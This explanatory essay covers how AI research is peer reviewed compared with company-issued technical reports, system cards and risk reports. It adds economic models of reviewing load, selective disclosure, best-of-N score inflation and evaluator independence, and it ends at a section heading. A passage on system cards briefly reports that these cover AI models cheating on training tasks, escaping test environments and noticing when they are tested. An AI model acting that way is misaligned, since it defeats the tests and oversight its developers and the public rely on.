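# Peer review of AI research, and why company studies are hard to check

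## How AI research is reviewed, and what companies publish instead

In peer review, independent experts judge a study before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. An editor or conference committee picks the experts. In artificial intelligence (AI), most reviewing happens at a few large annual conferences, where researchers from both universities and companies submit their work. But the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describe those systems mainly in documents that they write, approve and release themselves. Much of what the public knows about the capabilities and dangers of leading models comes from these documents.

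### One review cycle

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, is among the largest AI conferences. Its main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them, about one in four, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Its 2026 rules, set out in the *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026), are a fair example of how a big conference works.

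Authors upload a paper of at most nine pages, not counting references and appendices, with their names removed. They fill in a checklist on reproducibility and ethics. The organisers encourage them to attach code and data but don't require it. If a paper breaks the format or anonymity rules, the organisers can reject it without review, which is called a desk rejection.

Reviewers then bid on the papers they want to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign the papers. The reviewing website hides a paper from anyone who has shared an employer with one of its authors in the past three years, so a Google employee does not judge a Google paper. An area chair, a more senior researcher, oversees a batch of papers and their reviewers. Authors never learn who reviewed their paper, and reviewers must not try to find out who wrote it.

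Anonymity helps protect peer review from collusion and intimidation, as the organisers of ICLR, another large conference, found in their 2026 round. A user exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. ICLR (2026) immediately began to receive reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored all scores to what they had been before the authors replied and assigned every paper a new area chair.

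Papers normally receive three or four reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), which govern reviewing for the main language-research conferences, require three. At ICLR, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. NeurIPS reviewers had four weeks in 2026, from 29 May to 25 June, according to the guidelines for its evaluations and datasets track, which has the same dates as the main track (NeurIPS, 2026). Each reviewer writes an assessment, grades the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

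The reviewer also states a confidence from 1 to 5. On the form, a 3 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. Reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material, and the handbook makes running the code optional and warns about security. Acceptance is therefore evidence that several competent people found the main text convincing (a second set of reviewers might well have disagreed), but rarely that anyone ran the code.

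Next the authors reply. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) describes a step the organisers added before this in 2026. The area chair writes a short first summary to tell the authors which objections will decide the outcome, such as a possible error in a proof or a missing comparison, and which they can ignore. The authors had five days to respond, with up to 10,000 characters per review. They could report new results but could not upload a revised paper. A week of discussion with the authors followed, then a week of discussion between only the reviewers and the area chair.

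The area chair and a senior colleague then decide whether to accept the paper. The area chair can overrule a unanimous set of reviewers, but must write a justification as thorough as a full review. NeurIPS publishes the reviews and discussion for every accepted paper without the reviewers' names.

ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all 19,525 valid submissions, including 5,042 that the authors withdrew, presumably often after seeing their reviews. Of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, 39% were accepted.

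### Journals and preprints

A journal has no annual deadline. An editor sends the paper to referees, passes their objections to the authors, and sends the revised version back to the referees, sometimes for several rounds, until the editor accepts or rejects it. NeurIPS now gives some papers from AI journals a place at the conference. In 2026 there were 88, of which 64 came from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (NeurIPS, 2026).

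Journals can also attach a correction to a published paper or force its retraction, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, which argues that conferences need a track for refutations. The largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that could do either, so correcting a flawed paper is up to its authors. Schaeffer and colleagues add that a few weeks of reviewing is too short for even a diligent reviewer to find a deep flaw and demonstrate it.

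Computer scientists had treated conferences as their main venue long before the current AI boom, and a fixed calendar suits a field where a result can become outdated within a year. Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review or without it, are even faster. Physicists began the practice on the server arXiv in 1991, and AI researchers now use the same server for most of their work. Under the NeurIPS rules, a public preprint does not disqualify a submission, and an unreviewed preprint counts as earlier work, just as a published paper does, when the organisers judge whether a result is new. Other groups may have been building on a paper for months before reviewers reach a decision.

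### From papers to technical reports

Companies still submit many papers to peer review. IntuitionLabs' *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a software vendor's guide to the conference and so a rough source, lists 175 accepted papers that year from Google alone. Reviewed company papers cover training methods, theory, safety techniques and test design. But companies have largely stopped publishing reviewed accounts of their flagship models, meaning the most capable systems they offer, and reviewed claims about what those models can do.

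OpenAI's GPT series shows the change. In 2019, the company described GPT-2 in a report on its own website. No conference reviewed the report, but it explained the model's design, and OpenAI later released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training and uses to run). The GPT-3 paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2020 and won a best-paper award. It gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, as well as its architecture and the mixture of its training data. This was enough detail for Meta to build OPT-175B, a model of the same size and roughly the same ability, in 2022.

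OpenAI published the GPT-4 technical report in March 2023. It looked like a research paper and included many test results, such as scores on professional exams. OpenAI left out the architecture, model size, hardware, amount of computation, training data and training method, citing competition and safety, so a conference reviewer would have had little method to assess. Companies had skipped peer review before, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it was new to publish a long, scientific-looking report on a leading model with most of the science left out.

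Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek did not follow this example, and later published reports with far more technical detail, along with their models' weights. But companies now commonly withhold such details about closed models, which they offer only through their own services. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

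A paper about a flagship model would be hard to put through conference review, even if the developer wanted to. Reviewers would recognise the product at once. A product launch is also advertising, and NeurIPS may treat aggressive advertising of a paper under review as a violation of its anonymity rules. Review can also take longer than the time between releases. Anthropic released its 5.1 models in September 2026 and its 5.2 models on 9 November, a shorter gap than NeurIPS took that summer to get from the start of reviewing to the end of discussion. These are decent reasons for not delaying a launch until a conference has decided, but they do not explain the missing technical details, and they would not stop a company from submitting a full paper to a journal after the launch.

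### What companies release instead

Of the documents companies publish, the technical report is the most like a paper. According to Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, a technical report mainly makes claims about what the company built and how well it performs, while a system card mainly makes claims about how the company tested the system, restricted it and decided to release it.

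System cards grew out of model cards, short standard forms that researchers proposed in 2019 for stating a model's intended use and limits. The GPT-4 system card of 2023, an early example for a general-purpose model, drew on adversarial testing that involved more than fifty experts. The cards have since grown a great deal. The one Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 covers biological and cyber risk, attacks through text the model reads while working, cheating on training tasks, escapes from test environments, the model's awareness that it is being tested, and the model's welfare. It also includes findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

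Some of what companies publish is detailed. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan biological work using Mythos 5.2, and 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but scored no submission above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model stayed below its next threshold for biological risk. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that conclusion but complained that a reader cannot tell what higher number would have changed it. Mowshowitz also found that the section on how Anthropic trained the model did not differ meaningfully from those in earlier cards.

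Outsiders sometimes get a system card changed. Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The next day, it corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. It also removed a quotation it had credited to the wrong model. Anthropic made these corrections by choice, since no editor required them.

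A risk report is an argument, set out in numbered claims, about how dangerous a developer's current models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned without the company noticing. (Misalignment is behaviour or aims that depart from what the developer intended.) The part on misalignment alone is more than sixty pages long, compared with nine for a conference paper, and includes a short review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment.

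Of the documents AI companies publish, risk reports come closest to being peer reviewed. For a pilot version in 2025, Anthropic went through several rounds of revision with an internal stress-testing team and with METR. Both saw evidence that the public did not, and both wrote reviews that accepted the overall level of risk but doubted parts of the argument. Anthropic (2025) also showed them the passages it had redacted because they could help someone misuse a model or were commercially sensitive, and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. After reviewing one section of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to amend the public text along agreed lines, and committed to publishing a further review if the amendments changed its opinion.

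That is real scrutiny, but the company chose the reviewer, and publication did not depend on the reviewer's verdict. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the company's board, can now demand an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, as Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

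Blog posts that announce models reach the most readers but give the least support for their claims. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) credits the models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and completing software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible for the company's engineers. Anyone who has the file can check the formal proof with a proof-checking program, but only people inside Anthropic can judge whether the migrations would otherwise have been infeasible.

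| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | Who may question it before release | Who outside can force a change (law aside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Its authors | Area chair and senior colleagues | Anonymous reviewers | The conference, by rejecting it |
| Technical report | Company staff | The company | Colleagues, and anyone the company invites | Nobody |
| System card | Company staff, drawing on outside testers | The company; at OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group rules on risk thresholds | Colleagues, and outside testers on their own findings | Nobody |
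| Risk report | Company staff | The company | Internal reviewers; METR, where Anthropic has invited it | Nobody, though Anthropic's Trust can demand an outside review |
| Blog post | Company staff | The company | Colleagues | Nobody |

### Four depths of checking

The word "checked" covers several quite different activities, and they need different kinds of access.

The shallowest form of review is reading the argument. It requires only the document, if the document describes its methods. Conference reviewers mostly work at this depth, and outsiders can do the same for a system card after release. A centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula did this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how far a reader could verify each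 card. The centre did not test any model for the analysis.

Readers can catch serious mistakes in a paper that shows its reasoning. In a 2020 paper on training models to summarise text, OpenAI researchers gave a formula for how far a model's outputs shift if one draws *n* answers and keeps the best. They said the shift, measured as a statistical distance called KL divergence, equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Several later studies relied on this formula. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, other researchers eventually showed that the expression is only an upper limit, and a loose one. The error had passed peer review, but anyone with enough mathematics could find it because OpenAI had published the derivation.

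Re-running the code is a more thorough check. The checker needs the authors' programs, the data and, for a test of a language model, the model's recorded answers. Re-running can expose a grading bug or a miscalculated average, but it cannot show whether the recorded answers were typical of the model, because the checker uses the same ones.

To find that out, someone has to repeat the measurement on the same model. They need the test questions, the exact version of the model, and the harness. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and retries, and it can change the score considerably. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for reporting the conditions of an evaluation, adds other constraints that affect how rigorous a test can be: whether the testers could look inside the model, whether its safeguards were on, and how much computation, time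 and money they had.

An outsider usually gets only part of this with a closed model. A paying customer can put public test questions to the public product and often come close to a published coding or mathematics score, but cannot repeat a test whose questions the company keeps private or match a harness it has not released. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives Mythos only to organisations it has approved. Someone who repeats a biology test on Fable is therefore measuring the safeguards along with the model. The August risk report covers a system called Model 2 that Anthropic has not released, so the public cannot measure it at all.

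Rebuilding the model is the only check that can show whether the stated training method produces the stated result. It requires the architecture, the training data, the method and a lot of computing power. Meta had most of what it needed to rebuild GPT-3, but the GPT-4 report did not give anyone outside OpenAI enough information to try. Open weights let outsiders repeat measurements freely on a copy the company cannot alter, with the safeguards removed if necessary, but most developers who release weights withhold the training data needed to rebuild the model.

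## What economic models say about the incentives of reviewers, companies and critics

Every check described so far takes somebody's time or money, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Economists have long studied this problem, especially in markets where sellers know more than buyers. Their models are far simpler than the AI industry, so they can show the direction of an incentive's effect but seldom its size.

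### Reviewing as unpaid work

A careful review helps the authors, the conference and everyone who might otherwise have relied on a bad paper, but the anonymous reviewer gets very little. According to *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021), reviewers have no explicit incentives and take part entirely for pro-social reasons. They used to get an early look at unpublished work, but preprints have ended that benefit, as Bergstrom and Gross point out in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (2026).

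Reviewers are rarely penalized for careless reviews. In 2025 the computer-vision conference CVPR rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers because reviewers connected with them had abandoned their duties or written extremely poor reviews. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (Zhong, 2026) argues that such a harsh penalty can only apply to blatant cases. Most bad reviews are subtler, such as those that make the stock complaint that a paper "needs more experiments".

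Sculley, Snoek and Wiltschko (2019), in *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process*, warned that each author who submits a paper draws on a shared pool of reviewing time that nobody has much reason to refill. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate that each submission takes six hours of expert time, assuming three reviews of two hours each. On that assumption, reviewing for NeurIPS took about 184,000 hours in 2026, or 92 years of full-time work.

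Submissions are growing quickly at all the main venues:

| Venue | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 21,575 (2025) | 30,709 (2026) |
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | over 60,000 expected (2027) |
| ACL Rolling Review | 10,518 (January 2026) | 17,087 (May 2026) |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | about 500 every 60 days | about 500 every 19 days |

The latest NeurIPS count and the ICLR forecast come from Arbuzov and colleagues. The journal's figures come from *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a blog post by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman.

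The number of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) gives 8,633 reviewers in January and 10,636 in May, a 23% increase, while submissions increased by 62%. At three reviews per paper, the average load rose from 3.7 to 4.8 reviews per reviewer. The organisers lowered the qualifications for reviewers and gave extra work to authors with several submissions, and they admitted that this might make the reviews worse.

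### The review death spiral

Overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, and mistakes give people a reason to submit weak papers, which add to the reviewers' load. Researchers call this loop the "review death spiral". Bergstrom and Gross analyze it mathematically for journals with a fixed number of places, starting from a model of grant competitions that the economists Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani published in 2024. The same logic applies to a conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions.

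In the model, each author has a rough idea of how good their paper is. Submitting has a cost *c* and acceptance has a value *v*, so an author gains on average by submitting whenever the chance of acceptance exceeds *c*/*v*. If acceptance is worth ten times the cost of submitting, the author gains on average at any chance above 10%.

Reviewers see the paper's quality plus some random error. Suppose that we measure quality in standard deviations from the average paper, and that the conference accepts everything that scores above 1. If the reviewers' error has a standard deviation of 0.5, an average paper has a 2% chance of acceptance, and its author doesn't bother. If the error doubles to 1, the chance rises to 16%, and the author submits. Meanwhile, the chance for an excellent paper, two standard deviations above average, falls from 98% to 84%. (In the full model the bar moves as submissions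 change, but noisier reviewing still attracts more authors.)

The loop then runs as follows:

1. Submissions rise, for instance because AI tools make papers cheaper to write.
2. Editors ask their best reviewers to do more, or turn to less qualified ones.
3. Reviews become less accurate.
4. Authors of weaker papers see that they have a chance and submit, which takes the editors back to step 2 with a bigger pile.

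Rejected papers make the problem worse. Authors learn from an accurate rejection that their paper is weak, but they learn very little from a noisy one, so they send the same paper to the next venue, where new reviewers start over. Bergstrom and Gross also consider the extreme case where authors know exactly how good their papers are and can resubmit forever. Only the best papers are then submitted, and all of them are eventually published. In this case, reviewing serves only to make rejection common enough to deter authors with weaker papers.

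"Death spiral" somewhat overstates the model's result. The loop makes a given shock larger and slower to fade, but the load settles at a higher level instead of growing without limit. Extra submissions don't necessarily hurt readers either. But the model treats the quality of each paper as fixed, which leaves out an author who uses AI to write five poor papers instead of one good one. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) models that side of the problem as a game in which low-effort papers written to win acceptance can weaken reviewers' incentive to check, even though checking would keep such papers out.

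Some evidence fits the loop. ICLR reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of the May submissions to ACL Rolling Review came from authors with no available publication record. But a fast-growing field with tools that make papers easier to write would produce the same pattern even if bad reviewing had no effect on submissions. There is also some evidence against step 3. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, and they disagreed about equally often both times, although submissions had grown several-fold. Neither experiment covers the recent surge in submissions. A conference could test the loop directly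 by announcing better reviewing in a few subject areas and checking whether weak submissions fell there.

### Rationing, rewarding and paying

Conferences have mostly responded by limiting submissions. ICLR 2027 limits each person to 20 papers, and lets an author who has never published at a major venue submit one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has required each submission to name a qualified person who will review for the venue, and one person can cover at most two submissions. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for any spare capacity. The ACL rule addresses the commons problem most directly, because each submission has to supply some of the reviewing labour it uses.

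The caps on submissions look much weaker. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors had more than 20 submissions in the previous round. Zhong suspects that teams will drop a few names from their papers. At ICLR 2025 the most prolific author appeared on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author of more than seven. The limit on new authors does not save much reviewing time either. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, it blocked 3.6% of submissions and saved about 4% of the reviewing hours, and newcomers led 76% of the blocked papers. By ICLR's own figures, about 8% of submissions in 2026 both lacked a qualified reviewer and came from authors with more than one such paper, so the rule would have stopped fewer than 8%. The organisers expected far more of these papers for 2027. They also concede that the rule tempts qualified researchers to sell or give away their names as co-authors.

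*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* warns that making reviewing compulsory may crowd out the goodwill it depends on. Zhong calls compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison" because people who review only to protect their own submissions will do the minimum.

Two other proposals would reduce reviewers' work. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) studies a lottery in which authors volunteer for a chance of random rejection before review, so that reviewers have fewer papers and make fewer errors. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that an AI system screen out unready papers, authors rank short summaries of the rest, and only about 30% of submissions get full reviews. They estimate that this would take 3.4 hours per submission instead of six. But they assume that ranking a summary is as accurate as reviewing the full paper, which nobody has measured, and authors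 whose papers were eliminated in the early stages would get no written review.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, want authors to grade their reviewers. Authors could use the grades to take revenge for negative reviews, since they rate a review as more helpful when it recommends acceptance. Kim, Lee and Lee would therefore release each review in two parts. Authors would first see the summary, strengths and questions, and would grade how well the reviewer had understood the paper. They would see the weaknesses and the score only after grading. Reviewers in the top 10% and top 30% would earn digital badges for their academic profiles.

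Kim and colleagues discuss the objection that reviewers might pad the strengths or become lenient. Authors do tend to prefer longer reviews, even when the extra length adds no information. Recruiting reviewers could also get harder, since few people enjoy being graded. Kim and colleagues reply that conferences can limit length, reward thoroughness and try the scheme first at a small event. Their proposed "reviewer impact score", which would rise with the later influence of the papers someone had reviewed, seems weaker. It would reward reviewers for handling papers that became popular, but give them little credit for catching a false result that then received little attention.

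Zhong proposes a currency, OpenReview Points, that researchers could earn and spend across conferences. A standard review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer three more. Five points would let a reviewer skip an assignment, 50 would get an author an extra expert reviewer for a disputed paper, and 100 would cover conference registration. These amounts are only examples, but they would need adjusting. Someone who wrote 15 standard reviews a year would need almost seven years to earn free registration. A large laboratory could also save up points for extra reviews that a lone student would not have enough points to get.

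Both schemes require some measure of good reviewing, and people tend to shift their effort towards whatever is measured. Hullman (2026) makes this point about automated checks on papers in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. The paper uses what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party wants something hard to observe and so rewards a visible substitute. Points for each completed review would probably produce more reviews, but whether those reviews were better would depend on who judged them.

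Conferences could also pay reviewers. Sculley and colleagues suggested a fee per review, tied to a rubric for quality. At $50 an hour, the six hours of reviewing per paper would cost $300, or about $9 million for NeurIPS 2026. Bergstrom and Gross point out that wages would let a venue recruit more reviewers when submissions rose, which could break the loop, and that recent trials of modest payments have made reviewing faster. But funding the payments through submission fees would favour authors at rich institutions, and some people who now review out of duty might stop once they saw the rate.

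### What a company gains by staying silent

A company that publishes its own report has to decide which results to reveal. The basic theory of that decision dates from 1981, when the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, studied a seller who knows more than buyers about a product's quality. In their models, the seller may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can verify anything the seller discloses.

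Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect 0.5, so sellers above 0.5 gain by proving their quality. Buyers then know the silent sellers are below 0.5 and offer them 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 disclose as well. The offer falls to 0.125, and the process continues until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose. Buyers assume that a silent seller has the lowest possible quality, and everyone discloses even without a law requiring it.

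AI companies obviously don't disclose everything. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia offered one explanation: disclosure has a cost, *c*. Let *t* be the quality at which a seller is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. The silent sellers lie between 0 and *t*, so buyers offer them the average, *t*/2. A seller at *t* who discloses gets *t* − *c*. Setting these equal gives

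*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

If the cost of disclosing, *c*, is 0.2, sellers disclose only when their product is worth more than 0.4, and buyers pay 0.2 for a silent seller's product. A seller whose product is worth 0.45 discloses and keeps 0.25. A seller whose product is worth 0.35 stays silent, because it would keep only 0.15 by disclosing. Two-fifths of all sellers stay silent, and their products range from almost worthless to nearly as good as the weakest disclosed one. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no seller discloses.

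For an AI company, *c* would include staff time, delay, legal risk and the value of its secrets to competitors. OpenAI gave reasons of this kind for leaving so much out of the GPT-4 report. In Verrecchia's model, a reader who believes those reasons should still rate the company lower, because the average silent seller is at 0.2 and the average discloser is at 0.7.

That conclusion depends on disclosure costing every company the same amount, but the best company may have the most valuable secrets. If disclosure cost each seller more than half of its product's quality, for example, even the best would stay silent, and buyers could infer nothing from the silence. This seems to describe training methods fairly well. It is less convincing for test results, which usually reveal much less about how a company built its model.

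Sellers can also hide bad results when buyers don't know whether any results exist, a case the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose that disclosure is free but only half of the sellers have tested their product. Buyers cannot tell a seller who is hiding a bad result from one who never ran the test, so they don't assume the worst about silent sellers. Solving for the cutoff as before, a seller with a result hides it if it is below about 0.41. Readers face the same problem when a company's report leaves out a safety test, since the company may have done badly or may never have run the test. Publishing a list of every test the company ran, even without the scores, would make it much harder to hide bad results this way.

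All these models assume that buyers are suspicious enough when a company withholds a result. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that many people were not suspicious enough, and that players with poor results took advantage by withholding them. The models also assume that everyone in the audience agrees on which results are good. A high score on a hacking test may attract customers but alarm a regulator, so a company might want to hide a high score rather than a low one. Still, the central prediction is easy to test on any AI model that the public can use. Researchers can run the well-known tests that the company left out and check whether the AI model does worse on them, relative to its competitors, than on the tests in the report.

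### When nobody can verify the claim

If buyers cannot verify a claim, sellers can lie without penalty. Every seller then claims a quality of 1, so buyers ignore the claims and pay everyone the average price, 0.5. A seller with quality 0.9 gets 0.4 less than it would if it could prove its quality, while a seller with quality 0.1 gets 0.4 more. If high quality is expensive to produce, no seller has a reason to produce it. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described a similar collapse in the used-car market, where owners of good cars refuse to sell at the average price.

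Occasional checks help only if the penalty is large. Suppose a seller whose product has a quality of 0.3 can get an extra 0.6 by claiming 0.9, and an outsider checks one claim in ten. If the seller keeps the extra money even when caught, the penalty has to exceed 6, or six times the price of a perfect product, to deter the lie. For a large AI company, the main penalty is probably lost trust. That could be expensive for a firm that hopes to sell models for decades, but only if customers notice the lie and care about it.

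*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to papers. In its model, evaluators check some of the work directly and judge the rest by outward signs of quality. The paper derives how closely scores track the truth in this model, and finds a condition under which individual researchers no longer benefit from putting effort into getting things right.

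Company reports mix claims that customers can check with claims that they can't. Customers can quickly find out whether a public model fails at ordinary coding, so a company has little to gain from exaggerating its coding ability. They cannot check how much the model sped up work inside the company, or how an unreleased model behaved. The theory predicts more exaggeration in such claims. Researchers could test this prediction whenever a claim later becomes checkable, for instance when a company releases a model it described months earlier.

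### The best of several results

A company can mislead readers without publishing any false numbers. Suppose it trains ten equally good variants of a model, tests each one, and publishes only the highest score. The scores differ only by luck, so the highest one will usually overstate how good the model is.

If the scores vary independently around the true value and follow a bell curve, the highest of *N* scores will on average exceed the true value by the standard error multiplied by a number that depends only on *N*. For ten scores, that number is 1.54. On a test of 25 questions, the standard error is 10 points for a model whose true score is 50, so if the company publishes the highest of ten scores, it will typically report about 65.

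| Variants tested | 25 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 12.5 | 4.0 |

*Average inflation, in points, when every variant has a true score of 50%.*

Longer tests reduce the inflation a lot. The real inflation will usually be smaller than the table suggests, because variants that answer the same questions tend to get lucky or unlucky together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 15 points fall to about 11. Picking the top scorer does no harm, and if some variants really are better, it is partly a sensible choice of product. But it is a mistake to report the score that decided the choice, when the company could test the winner once more on new questions and publish that score instead.

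Companies can try many variants of a model in private before they put one on a public leaderboard. Re-running the code would not expose this, because the published score is real. A reader would need to know how many variants the company had tried. Companies can also choose which tests to report. If a company compares its model with an equally good one on 20 tests, its model will win about ten by chance, and the company can publish only the wins.

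Academics can also search through many analyses for one they like, and AI makes this easier. Hullman describes a model by Fishman and Sekeres (2026) of the robustness checks in economics papers, in which authors repeat an analysis with different choices to show that the result holds. In their model, a paper written with AI would need about 7,000 checks, instead of the usual 50 or so, to keep the rate of false discoveries the same.

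The best-of-*N* model predicts that the winning variant's score will drop when outsiders re-test it on fresh questions, and that the drop will be larger for short tests and for companies that tried many variants. Scores would also drop on fresh questions if the training data contained the original test questions, but that drop would not depend on how many variants the company had tried.

### Who pays for criticism

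Suppose that an independent re-test of a model costs $50,000 and saves 1,000 businesses $1,000 each by helping them avoid a product that wouldn't work for them. The re-test is worth $1 million in total, but no business will spend $50,000 to save $1,000, and each can read the result for free if somebody else publishes it. Nobody will run the re-test unless a funder cares about the total benefit.

Academic critics work for recognition instead of money, and they get little of it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a paper on a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned rival. The researcher said that the field would not value a publication about this, and never documented the error outside Twitter. Another critic published in the peer-reviewed online journal *Distill* and got 2% as many citations as the paper being criticized. When a team re-examined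 16 prominent papers in deep reinforcement learning, some six years old, they found that many of the claimed improvements were not real, though the field had spent years building on them.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore want the big conferences to create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with the same prestige as the main one. Researchers could submit critiques of other people's papers or of their own. Experts would review the critiques, and the researchers being criticised would take part in that review. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer this name to "Reproducibility" because a reproducible result can still be presented in a misleading way. They give the example of papers predicting that AI models would degrade as they trained on the output of earlier models. The result followed from the papers' assumptions, but one of those was that developers would throw away all their older data.

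The track would give critics the credit they now lack and more time than conference reviewers get. It would also need expert reviewers, who are already scarce. It could reward critics for overclaiming, as the main track does authors. Letting the original authors take part could help catch unfair attacks, but it could also discourage critics with valid objections. The proposal targets research papers, so it would do little about system cards or launch posts unless organisers also accepted critiques of those.

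Competitors have the money and the motive to attack a company's claims. In 1986 Milgrom and the economist John Roberts showed that competition between interested parties can bring out the truth even when the audience is naive, if the parties have opposed interests and can prove what they say. A company that sells a rival coding model can run both products and publish the comparison. It will publish only the comparisons it wins, but the other company can do the same. Competition doesn't work this way for internal results, because the rival has no evidence to show. It also fails when the whole industry would prefer that the public not look closely, as might happen with a safety weakness that every company shares.

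### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Someone who wants to check internal claims needs access, and usually only the company can grant it. This gives even an evaluator that takes no money a reason to be gentle. If the evaluator values future access at *V*, and a harsh report would reduce its chance of another invitation by *d*, then publishing that report loses it *d* × *V* in expected future access. Publishing also brings a benefit *b*, from reputation and from telling the public something useful. The evaluator does better by softening the report whenever *d* × *V* is greater than *b*. For example, if *V* is 100, *d* is 30 percentage points and *b* is 20, the evaluator loses 30 by being candid and gains only 20.

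This pressure can work without any threat from the company, because the evaluator only has to guess how the company would react. The evaluator can soften its report without writing anything false, by choosing a milder word, leaving a doubtful result for next time, or raising the worst problem privately. The pressure is stronger where only a few companies have models worth studying, because losing one company means losing a large part of the evaluator's work. It is weaker for an evaluator whose funders and readers value bluntness, and METR did publish its doubts about parts of Anthropic's pilot risk report.

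Published reviews could lean towards the company even if every evaluator were honest, because experts differ in how worried they are and a company can keep inviting the less worried ones. Readers would find it hard to tell from the reports whether the company had selected such evaluators or the evaluators had softened their criticism, and the two problems need different remedies. Guaranteed future access would help an evaluator who is afraid of exclusion, but it would not affect whom the company chooses in the first place.

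A good test of the theory comes from another industry. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. Under the normal system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much each change mattered. The Gujarat auditors also depended on fees more than on access. A similar trial in AI would need companies to open their models to evaluators they had not picked.

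## Experiments on how well peer review works

Economic models suggest that overloaded reviewers will make mistakes, but don't show how many. Conferences and journals have run experiments to find out. Most test whether reviewers agree with each other or favour famous authors. Far fewer test whether reviewers catch false claims, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a company's results.

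### One paper, two committees

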